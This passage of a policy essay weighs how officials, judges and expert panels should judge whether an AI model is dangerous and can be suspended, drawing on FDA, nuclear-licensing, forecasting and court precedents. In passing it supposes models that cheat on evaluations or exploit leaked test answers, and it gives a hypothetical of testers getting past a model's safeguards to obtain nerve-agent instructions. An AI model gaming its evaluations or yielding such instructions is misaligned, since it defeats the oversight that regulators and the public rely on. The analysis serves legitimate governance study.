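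| Atomic Safety and Licensing Board | One member experienced in legal hearings and two technical members | Two of the three votes | The board, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews its decision |
| Federal court after *Daubert* | A judge, sometimes with a jury; each side hires experts | Their own testimony, if the judge admits it | The judge or jury |
| Science court (proposed) | Scientists from outside the disputed field, with an advocate for each side | A published statement of the facts | Officials |

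The FDA's advisory committees normally meet in public, so the public can see when the agency goes against their advice. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security would also only advise, but the department would not have to disclose that advice to anyone outside it.

Drug scheduling gives health officials more power. Before the Attorney General can permanently control a drug, the Department of Health and Human Services must evaluate it. The department's scientific and medical conclusions bind the Attorney General, who can't control the drug if the department recommends against it. Justice Department lawyers advised in 2024 that the scientific conclusions stop being strictly binding once formal rulemaking begins but still deserve significant deference.

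An AI law could copy this by letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, veto a suspension if it concluded that a model gave no real help with weapons. The Secretary could still decline to suspend a model after a worrying result. But the drug law has a large exception that lets the Attorney General control a drug for two years, and then for a third, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General only has to consider the health department's comments first, so the experts have no veto in the situation most like an emergency AI order. The health department's formal recommendation also comes from a cabinet secretary, who may not share the scientists' view.

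The nuclear licensing board combines both kinds of knowledge. In one case, a company wanted to store used nuclear fuel in Skull Valley, Utah, under a route that F-16 fighters took to a training range. Commission policy required the site to withstand any accident with at least a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. In 2003 the board put the chance of a crash into the site at about four in a million a year, which blocked the licence. Two years later, after hearing evidence on whether a crash would break open the steel and concrete casks, it decided by two votes to one that the chance of a radioactive release was below the limit.

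The commission had already decided how much risk was acceptable, so the board could focus on the engineering and the probability. The board also had records of past F-16 crashes, while an AI board would have no comparable records. The licensing process took eight years, and any AI model would be obsolete by the end of a process that long.

Judges with no scientific training must often choose between rival experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), two families claimed that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused their children's birth defects. The drug's maker cited more than 30 published studies that had found no link, and the families offered eight experts who disagreed. The Supreme Court told trial judges to check whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid before admitting it. The Court said they should consider whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists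 have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong, and whether the field accepts it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist worried that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

If Commerce had to ask a judge to suspend a model, the developer could use *Daubert* to challenge a test with an unknown error rate. The judge might then exclude a careless test, but could also exclude the best available test of a new danger because nobody has had time to measure how often it fails.

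The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the science court in 1967, and a presidential advisory group developed the idea in 1976. Advocates would cross-examine each other's witnesses before a panel of scientists with no stake in the dispute. The panel would publish what it thought was true and make no recommendation. In the 1970s, Minnesota's governor tried to arrange one for a dispute over a power line, but the farmers who opposed the line didn't accept that the argument was only about scientific facts, and the court never met. An AI developer and the government might also have trouble agreeing on which questions to leave out of such a court.

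### How often the FDA follows its committees

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees between 2010 and 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with its decisions, or 88%. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers an earlier period and includes medical devices. In that study, the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations, most often when the committee was divided.

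The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees. In the earlier one, the FDA was stricter in 75% of the disagreements. This is partly because committees usually vote yes, which gives the agency more chances to be stricter than they are. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the agency was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones, a small difference.

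The later study found mostly approvals after negative votes, but the result depends on how long one waits.

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its advisers in 22 of the 30 disagreements (73%), almost the same share as in the earlier study. By the end, it had been more lenient in 20 of 25 (80%). The FDA approved many of these drugs years after the negative vote, when new evidence may have appeared, so it hadn't necessarily rejected its advisers' reasoning. But it rarely asked them to review any new evidence. It held second votes on only eight drugs, and six of those changed from no to yes.

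The votes most similar to a finding of danger are those on whether to restrict or withdraw a drug already on sale. The FDA went against five of these 34 votes. It declined to impose three restrictions that its advisers wanted, and it asked a company to withdraw two uses of a cancer drug that the advisers wanted to keep. These numbers are too small to show that either the FDA or its advisers were generally more cautious.

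It is also hard to say who was right. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024, but said it was moving resources to another treatment. There is a little more evidence about disagreements among the FDA's own reviewers. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) studied 174 new medicines. The agency later took safety action on 38% of the medicines that reviewers had disagreed about and 62% of the rest. The disputed medicines more often carried the most serious type of warning from the start, so the disagreement may have led the agency to deal with problems early.

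An agency can also avoid disagreeing with its expert advisers by not consulting them. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that advisory committees reviewed 59% of newly approved drugs in 2011 but only 6% in 2021. The FDA went against three of its seven committee votes in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Over the previous five years, it had gone against 16% of votes. At that rate, the FDA would go against three or more of seven votes about 9% of the time by chance, so the fall in meetings is better evidence that it was relying less on its advisers.

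Craven reports that the FDA seldom explained why it rejected an advisory committee's negative vote, but did so in detail for aducanumab after a public outcry. A legislature that wants similar advice on AI models should therefore specify when the official must ask for it and require a written answer to any objection.

### Specialists and skilled forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, estimated the chance of several disasters before 2100. The institute rewarded them for accurate predictions and persuasive arguments.

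| Median estimate | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

The participants argued for months, but their views barely converged. A later project by the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups seem to have understood each other's arguments fairly well. Much of their remaining disagreement came from different general views of how the world works, such as whether it usually changes slowly.

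By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions, and both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. They had assigned probabilities to various scores on three standard tests and to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For the Olympiad alone, the specialists had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

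This supports relying more on specialists to judge what models can do, although their record was still poor. It doesn't show that they were right about the risk of catastrophe. Across all subjects with results, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did better on short-term questions didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term danger.

In another 2025 study, the institute separated forecasts of AI ability from forecasts of harm more clearly. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most didn't expect such a model before 2030, but testing that spring suggested that one already existed. If so, their forecast of ability was years out when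 they made it, though nobody can yet check the 1.5%. An official who had asked only for their overall estimate of the risk would not have seen the mistake about ability.

The gap between specialists and forecasters may have narrowed. In June 2026 the institute reported that its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, on a demanding definition, was 2050, while the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute also warned in 2026 that, based on recent test scores, the median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. However, the 2022 comparison involved different people and a different question, and the two groups could agree on when AI will become very capable but still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

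### Why the public fears different things

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while a group of 15 risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year.

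The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, even though they also thought it killed very few people in a normal year. They did so partly because they feared a rare disaster, and also because the danger was unfamiliar and hard for individuals to control. An official should take such concerns seriously when deciding what risk is acceptable, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a particular model can design a pathogen.

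Later researchers questioned how much experts differ from the public. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies in 2001 and found little good evidence that experts judge risks more accurately. The groups often differed in age, sex and education as well as expertise, and few studies had a correct answer to compare their judgments with. Slovic himself helped show that experts disagree with each other in predictable ways. In a survey he published with two colleagues in 1992, toxicologists in industry thought chemicals were safer than toxicologists at universities did.

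### What these studies leave open

Nobody has compared the findings of a cabinet secretary, a judge and a panel of scientists who were given the same evidence about an AI model and the same standard of proof, and the existing studies measure other things.

The FDA studies mostly compare one group of experts with another, since the agency employs thousands of scientists. The high rate of agreement between the agency and its advisers could mean that the agency listens to them, that they guess what it already plans to do, or that it asks questions likely to produce the answer it wants. Forecasters in the tournament considered all of AI over most of a century and a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people, whereas an official would have to judge whether one model might contribute to 51 deaths. The forecasters also didn't have to hear a developer's reply or defend their reasons in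 court. Slovic's participants ranked risks in a survey, with no evidence to study and no power to restrict anything.

For a fairer test, researchers could hide a dangerous ability in some models, give officials, judges and specialists identical case files, and count how often each group reached the right answer. This would measure only how well they judge what a model can do, but a court could learn a good deal from the results.

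### The case against leaving it to experts

Many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, used to, or hope to. A government can make these experts disclose their connections, keep them off cases about their former employers, and ask for claims that someone else can check, rather than exclude them all. A biased engineer's demonstration that a jailbreak works is still good evidence if an independent tester can repeat it.

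Experts may also share assumptions, so a panel's unanimous verdict can be weaker evidence than it appears, as when two psychiatrists agree after reading the same misleading file. Forecasters from other fields can help, provided everyone writes down an estimate before the discussion starts.

Experts sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. In April 2026 an FDA committee voted six to three against a breast cancer drug. McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, quotes a former FDA official who attended and thought the members had become "fixated" on whether patients lived longer. The trial was too small to show this, as both the company and the FDA had told the members. They may reasonably have thought longer life was the only benefit worth having, but that is a value judgment.

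An AI panel that voted on whether a model was "safe" would invite the same confusion. It could instead vote separately on whether the model gives working instructions, how likely someone is to use them, and whether the law's limit is exceeded. If the panel thinks the limit is too high, it can tell the legislature.

### The case against leaving it to officials and judges

People without technical training may misread tests. Around the time *Daubert* was changing state courts, researchers surveyed 400 American state judges about its criteria. Most judges supported screening experts, but only about one in 20 showed a clear understanding of falsifiability or error rates. A judge who doesn't understand error rates could easily overlook the base rate when a test flags a model.

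A good hearing reduces this problem because each side has a reason to explain the other's mistakes. Judge Lin could see without engineering expertise that the Pentagon had no answer to Anthropic's evidence about how its models worked once the military had deployed them. Generalists are often good at noticing when an argument is missing a step. They do worse when both sides have plausible technical answers, or when only the developer's people understand the system.

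Officials may also follow headlines or political instructions. In early 2026 Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, overruled his staff and refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine. BioSpace's *FDA's Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like 'Fiat'* reports that the agency reversed course about a week later, after its commissioner spoke to President Trump. Prasad is a doctor, so expertise in a related field didn't prevent the dispute. The President's involvement may have corrected a mistake, but it also showed companies that calling the White House can matter more than evidence.

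Expert panels don't remove politics from a decision either. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s movement had promoted. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that there was no substantive evidence of their benefits or safety. Whoever chooses the experts can influence their finding, and may find it useful to have scientists share the blame.

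Political influence is easier to defend when the question is how much risk to accept. A president who promised voters more caution about AI, or less, should be able to change the risk limit. But an election can't change whether a safeguard works, and a finding should make clear whether the limit or the safeguard's effectiveness has changed.

### Who pays the evaluators

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers would pay the outside evaluators who examine their models. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random to some of the factories, paid from a common fund, and checked by a second team. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution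 limit, and the factories they audited started polluting less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the common fund would have worked without the random assignment and the checks. Measuring smoke is also easier to repeat than judging whether a model could help a terrorist. The experiment is still a strong reason not to rely only on a rule against paying for a favourable result, because even without such a bonus, the Gujarat auditors knew that an honest report might lose them the customer.

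In its June framework, Anthropic suggests a common industry fund as one option, along with a waiting period before evaluators can take certain jobs and disclosure of any shares they own. The framework would also let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report. Anthropic would give up some control under these rules, which makes the proposal more credible. But if companies manage the fund themselves, they could still punish a strict evaluator by refusing to renew its contract.

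The government could do the evaluations instead. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, that this might be faster and more independent, because there are only about five leading developers to examine. She was assessing an OpenAI proposal that would require CAISI to test advanced models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model under that plan, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore become almost meaningless if CAISI were understaffed, even if no one repealed it.

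If five companies each released six models a year, and testing each model took ten specialists six weeks, CAISI would need about 35 specialists working all year just to test them. It would need more staff time to investigate incidents and prepare for hearings. CAISI has to hire these specialists from the same small group that AI companies want. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and leading AI companies pay many researchers several times that.

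Hiring rules can also keep agencies from bringing in the experts they need. BioSpace reports that during a federal hiring freeze in 2025, the FDA couldn't recruit temporary committee members who knew the diseases under discussion, and that an insider described one cancer meeting as "absolute chaos". Responding to an AI emergency could easily require unusual expertise, such as knowledge of the control systems of water plants. CAISI would do better to have such experts under contract before an emergency starts.

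Khan also criticizes the plan to have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it tests. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the companies have the models and much of the expertise. But an agency that learns from one company how to measure danger may come to see that company's blind spots as normal. CAISI could publish its methods for comment where secrecy allows, and use some tests that no developer has seen.

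### Who can fire the decision-maker

For 90 years, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. An AI safety commission of this type would have been an obvious way to protect technical judgments from politics. The U.S. Supreme Court made this much harder in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), when it held six to three that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will because they exercise executive power.

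The Supreme Court's decision overturning removal protections at independent agencies doesn't affect the cabinet secretary who would make the finding under the FRONTIER Act, since presidents could always dismiss cabinet secretaries. But a new commission with power to suspend AI models would almost certainly exercise executive power too. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the ruling will invalidate similar protections at other agencies, including those that regulate energy and consumer products. The same reasoning probably applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can review the decisions of its expert licensing boards.

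If Congress protected an AI commission anyway, that protection might also weaken the commission's findings. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026) points out that companies can now challenge an agency's structure before a court looks at the evidence.

The majority reasoned that officials must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the public. This is a good argument for letting an elected government decide what risk to accept, but it is much less persuasive for the question of what a model can do, because a scientist who fears dismissal may leave out an inconvenient result. The dissenting justices thought Congress had designed these commissions to be independent.

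Some job protection remains possible. On the same day, the Court let a governor of the Federal Reserve keep her job while she challenged her dismissal, treating the central bank as a special case because of its history. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that the Court also left open whether lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants can have job protection. The scientists who test a model might therefore keep protection that the official who signs the order can't have. Congress can probably also require some commission members to have relevant expertise, as it did with the insurance seat on the council that designated MetLife.

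Federal judges serve for life, so *Slaughter* doesn't affect them. Anthropic's proposal to send suspensions to a judge is therefore more valuable than it would have been a year earlier, at least for a developer that fears political punishment, but it doesn't help the judge understand the tests.

### The minimum each question requires

To judge what a model can do, a deciding body needs at least two people who have run similar tests themselves and have no financial tie to the developer or its close rivals. One should know the dangerous subject, such as virology, and another should know how AI tests go wrong. They need the full records of the test, since a summary might not show that the model cheated. They should also be able to repeat a crucial part of the test, or have someone independent repeat it.

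To estimate the likelihood of harm, the body needs several people who have tracked the accuracy of their past forecasts, and someone with clearance to see intelligence about attackers. Each should estimate the probability of harm over a stated period before hearing the others' estimates. Where secrecy allows, the body should then publish the range as well as the median. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, an official who sees only the median won't know how much the estimators disagree.

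To decide whether the risk is acceptable, an official needs legal authority and a limit set in advance, preferably by the legislature, but doesn't need a technical qualification. The official should also be able to explain, without an adviser's help, what the model can do, what remains unknown and who a suspension would harm, because otherwise someone else is in effect making the decision.

The Secretary of Commerce could meet these requirements by using CAISI, outside forecasters and the intelligence agencies, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to use all three. A judge would start with less help. Federal judges can already appoint a neutral expert to advise them, although they rarely do, and a law could require them to appoint one in cases about suspending an AI model. The court would need a list of qualified people before the first case, since finding an expert whom neither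 side employs could take longer than a 45-day order lasts.

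## How courts review a finding of danger

A judge can decide beforehand whether a dangerous model should be suspended, or review the official's decision afterwards. The same evidence can lead to opposite results depending on which role the judge has.

### One record, three procedures

Suppose the Commerce Department suspects that ordinary users can get past a model's safeguards and obtain working instructions for a nerve agent. It has three evaluations:

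- government testers got past the safeguards in 9 of 60 attempts, but with one of the developer's filters switched off;
- a university laboratory succeeded with the same technique, on last month's version of the model;
- the developer's verifier spent three weeks on the current version, with every filter running, and failed each time.

Two evaluations point to danger and one doesn't, but that count shouldn't settle the question. The university copied the government's technique, so it may have repeated the government's mistakes. The verifier tested the product people actually use, but the developer pays it. A sensible person could conclude either that the bypass probably works or that it probably doesn't.

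If the law requires a judge to approve the suspension first, she weighs the evidence herself. If she is only 40% confident that the bypass works, she must refuse under the preponderance of the evidence standard, and the model stays in use.

Another law might let the Secretary of Commerce decide and require the court to ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the decision. Since 1938 the Supreme Court has defined this as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". The same judge, still 40% confident, would probably uphold the suspension, because a reasonable Secretary could have believed the government's testers.

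Under arbitrary and capricious review, which the FRONTIER Act would apply to final orders, the judge looks mainly at the Secretary's reasoning. She would again uphold the suspension if the Secretary had explained why the switched-off filter made little difference.

Suppose reasonable people could put the chance that the bypass works anywhere between 30% and 70%. A judge deciding the question herself would use her own estimate, but a judge reviewing the Secretary's finding would, in effect, uphold it because the top of that range exceeds 50%. If the Secretary had to meet a higher standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence (about 75%), the finding should fail because even 70% is too low, but only if the reviewing judge takes the higher standard into account.

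| | Judge approves first | Substantial evidence | Arbitrary and capricious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's question | Am I persuaded? | Could a reasonable person find this evidence sufficient? | Did the Secretary consider what matters and explain the choice? |
| The Secretary explains why the verifier's test is less convincing | No suspension | Suspension upheld | Suspension upheld |
| The Secretary never mentions the verifier's test | No suspension | Doubtful, because the court must consider the evidence on both sides | Suspension probably struck down |

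The D.C. Circuit, which would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act, has said since 1984 that both kinds of review require the same amount of factual support. Either is far easier to satisfy than a standard that requires persuading the judge. On this record, a different Secretary who trusted the verifier and lifted the order would probably win in court too.

A developer that wins a review case may still not get its model back. The court usually returns the matter to the agency, which can issue the same order with better reasons. The D.C. Circuit sometimes leaves a defective order in force in the meantime if cancelling it would be disruptive.

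### What an agency has to explain

The leading case on agency reasoning concerns a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the rule in 1981. Carmakers planned to use mostly automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency decided it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use.

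In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal agency had been arbitrary and capricious in cancelling its rule that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Even if detachable belts were useless, the agency could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, but it never discussed that option. The carmakers' lawyers suggested reasons for rejecting it, such as problems with small cars, but the Court would consider only reasons the agency had given.

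According to the Court, an agency normally fails the test if it does any of these things:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely overlooks an important part of the problem;
- gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence;
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

The Court accepted that agencies must often act before the evidence is conclusive. It let the agency decide how far to trust surveys in which automatic belts had more than doubled belt use, because many of the drivers surveyed were not typical. But an agency can't justify a decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty". It must explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more.

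An order to suspend a model because the Commerce Department "cannot rule out" a danger would have the same defect. The Secretary would also need to consider a filter that blocks the dangerous questions instead of a suspension. *State Farm* doesn't require an agency to discuss every conceivable alternative, but a filter would be as obvious an alternative as the airbag was, because the FRONTIER Act expressly allows partial restrictions.

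Four justices would have upheld the agency's reasoning about belts, though not about airbags. Pierce (2026) quotes their partial dissent, in which Justice Rehnquist argued that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits. Applied to AI, his argument would let a new president accept more or less risk than the last one, but it wouldn't excuse a Secretary who misreported the test results.

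### Predictions at the edge of science

Judges give agencies more freedom when the science is unsettled. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment after permanent burial. Nobody had buried waste this way, and the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. According to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, the Court wrote that judges must generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science." The Commission had also disclosed the uncertainty and made cautious estimates elsewhere in the same table of environmental effects.

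A Secretary who suspended an AI model would certainly cite this case. It most strongly supports a forecast, such as how a model might behave once it runs thousands of tasks without supervision. It gives less support to a finding that a bypass gets past a filter, because the Court distinguished scientific predictions from "simple findings of fact", and testers can check a bypass in an afternoon.

The deference also depends on expertise. If the Commerce Department's own AI testers had advised against the suspension, the developer could argue that the Secretary had overruled the expertise that judges are supposed to respect. Deference can also protect a finding that a model is safe. In *Baltimore Gas* the Court deferred to an assumption that a danger was negligible, so an official who wrongly cleared a model could rely on that decision too.

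### Who decides what "imminent" means

Courts defer to agencies much more on facts and predictions than on the meaning of a statute. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference. Judges must now use their own judgment about what a statute means. Bolinder (2026) stresses that a court must establish that the agency had legal authority before asking whether it acted arbitrarily.

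In the earlier example of a pathogen that takes three years to produce, the judge would decide for herself whether the FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent" covers a disaster that far off. If it does, she would return to deferential review of whether the model gives that help. A developer with a weak case on the biology might therefore do better to argue about the definition.

Congress can still give an agency some choice over a word's meaning. For instance, it could instruct the Secretary to define "material" by regulation, and a court would then check only that the definition stays within the limits Congress set. Section 8 contains no such instruction for "imminent".

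Courts may apply the rule in *Loper Bright* less strictly when national security is at stake. Two years after that decision, the D.C. Circuit still resolved ambiguities in the government's favour in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

A developer could argue that an older emergency statute that never mentions AI does not let an official shut down a leading model. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, according to the National Law Review, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a power to "regulate" imports in an economic emergency did not include a power to impose tariffs, partly because Congress must speak clearly when it hands over decisions of vast economic importance. The developer could apply the same reasoning to the shutdown.

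### Evidence that the developer can't see

In March 2012 the Chinese-owned Ralls Corporation bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. CFIUS, the government committee that screens foreign investment, thought the purchase threatened national security. Ralls met the committee and answered its questions, but never learned what the evidence against it was. That September, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

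The investment law barred courts from reviewing the President's action, but the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that Ralls could still claim the government had denied it due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Before the government took its property, worth about $6 million, Ralls was entitled to notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The meetings did not meet these requirements, because Ralls could not address concerns it had never heard.

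Ralls did not have to show that its answers would have changed the President's mind. But the court would not order the government to disclose classified evidence, and it left the finding of danger beyond review. *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reports that a lower court then ordered the committee to hand over its unclassified evidence, consider a written reply and update its advice. The committee still wanted Ralls to sell, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*.

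Suppose Commerce suspends a model because it did alarmingly well on the National Security Agency's classified cyber test. Under *Ralls*, the developer might learn the model version, the general type of attack and any unclassified analysis, but it could not see the tasks. It could submit its own test results, but it could not discover that the model had found a leaked answer or that the scoring program was faulty, either of which may be its best defence.

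The FRONTIER Act seems to require more disclosure. The U.S. House text requires the Secretary to hand over "all information" behind a provisional order at the hearing on that order, with no stated exception for classified material. Other parts of section 8 allow redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress. A developer would argue that the drafters knew how to protect secrets and deliberately did not do so here. The government would reply that courts rarely read a general disclosure rule as overriding official secrecy.

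If the judge reads the classified evidence alone, no one with access to it has both the knowledge and the motive to find its flaws. A better arrangement would let a few of the developer's lawyers and engineers get security clearances and examine the test under a duty of secrecy. Federal courts already use cleared lawyers in some terrorism cases.

### When the law closes the courts

Congress can also forbid some lawsuits altogether. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mullin v. Doe* (25 June 2026) concerned temporary protection for Syrians and Haitians living in the United States. The statute allows "no judicial review of any determination" by the Secretary of Homeland Security about ending that protection. Lower courts had allowed people to challenge how the Secretary reached her decision, as distinct from the decision itself.

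The Court rejected this distinction. The Secretary had to consult other agencies, and the challengers complained that her department had sent the State Department only a terse email about Syria. The majority reasoned that choosing to send such an email was a determination, or part of one. When the challengers warned that a Secretary could then decide by tossing a coin, the Court answered that Congress could stop such abuse, for example by controlling the department's funding.

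*Mullin* left open whether the law also barred constitutional claims. Justice Samuel Alito noted that Congress must be clear if it wants to bar such claims, but found that the Haitians' discrimination claim would probably fail anyway. *Ralls* still matters because it rests on the Constitution.

If Congress applied the same wording to AI, a developer could lose its model after an equally careless consultation and have no remedy under ordinary administrative law. The FRONTIER Act is less severe because courts can review final orders. But a Secretary with a weak case has a reason to let a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, since the developer would then have no way to get a ruling on the evidence.

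The bill's exception for constitutional claims doesn't clearly cover a complaint like Ralls's, which challenges an official's action under the law rather than the law itself. A judge would probably hesitate to read the bill as permanently barring that claim, but would have much less reason to hear a nonconstitutional argument that the tests were poor.

A developer also could not safely ignore an order and defend itself later. Each day of violation could cost $10 million, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could not challenge the validity of a final order in a case brought to enforce it.

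### Approval before the order

Judges already approve urgent measures in advance. They issue search warrants and gun removal orders within hours, often after hearing only one side. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can also grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other party, normally for up to 14 days. If Anthropic's draft allowed similar procedures, officials could get the judge's approval it requires without waiting for a full lawsuit.

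Requiring a judge's early approval is useful even if the judge nearly always agrees. An official who must describe the evidence to an outsider the same day is more likely to notice that nobody has tested the current version of the model. Review months later does less to make officials check their evidence, and by then the developer may have lost its customers.

One argument against early approval is that courts may act too slowly. A bypass can spread online in minutes, while a judge might need two days just to understand the test. Some cases take far longer. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) counted more than ten years of rulemaking and litigation before *Baltimore Gas* ended, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Michigan coal plant order over a year after it expired.

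These examples show the danger of open-ended litigation more than the danger of a quick preliminary decision by a judge. The objection about expertise is harder to answer. A judge who must decide quickly, hears only from the government, and doesn't know the technology will probably approve the request. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the United States, has this weakness. It approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

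### Approval soon after the order

Under the same surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance immediately in an emergency but must apply to the court within seven days, and the surveillance must stop if the judge denies the application. An AI law could adopt a similar compromise by letting a suspension start at once but lapse unless a judge approved it within a week.

In the earlier rough illustration, a suspension costs $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day. If a bypass works and creates a 5% annual chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, and a suspension would halve that risk, each day of waiting adds about $34 million in expected harm. The table assumes that both amounts accumulate evenly.

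| Rule | Cost if the bypass works | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two days for a judge | About $68 million in expected harm | None |
| Suspend now, judge decides within 7 days | None from waiting | About $38 million |
| Suspend now, no judge for 45 days | None from waiting | About $247 million |

Requiring a judge to approve an immediate order within a week of its issue keeps nearly all of the order's protection and prevents most of the harm from a mistaken order, provided that the judge can recognise the mistake. For a less urgent danger, such as a pathogen that takes years to grow, a two-day delay would do little harm, so approval beforehand makes more sense.

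The Constitution probably allows the government to issue an order before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer could take 30 days and would come from the department that issued the order.

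Automatic expiry is simpler because nobody has to judge anything. But it ends justified suspensions along with mistaken ones, and officials may renew the order, as they did with the Michigan coal plant. It also matters who is harmed by a court's delay, because that side has to get to court quickly. That is the government if an order lapses without a judge's approval, and the developer if the order continues until a judge blocks it. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be the developer once the Secretary issues a final order. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit, but the bill sets no deadline for the ruling, and suing would not pause the order.

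A technical adviser would make a quick decision more reliable. Since 2015 the surveillance court has kept a list of at least five outsiders with security clearance whom it can call on, some for their technical knowledge. A court for AI suspensions could do the same. In the nerve agent example, an adviser might help most by telling the judge to have someone rerun the government's test that night with the missing filter switched on.

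### The free-speech objection

A developer might also argue that a suspension violates the First Amendment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this argument after the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It says AI tools are speech because they express their developers' views and choices and help users express themselves. It also says one official should not be able to shut down entire models.

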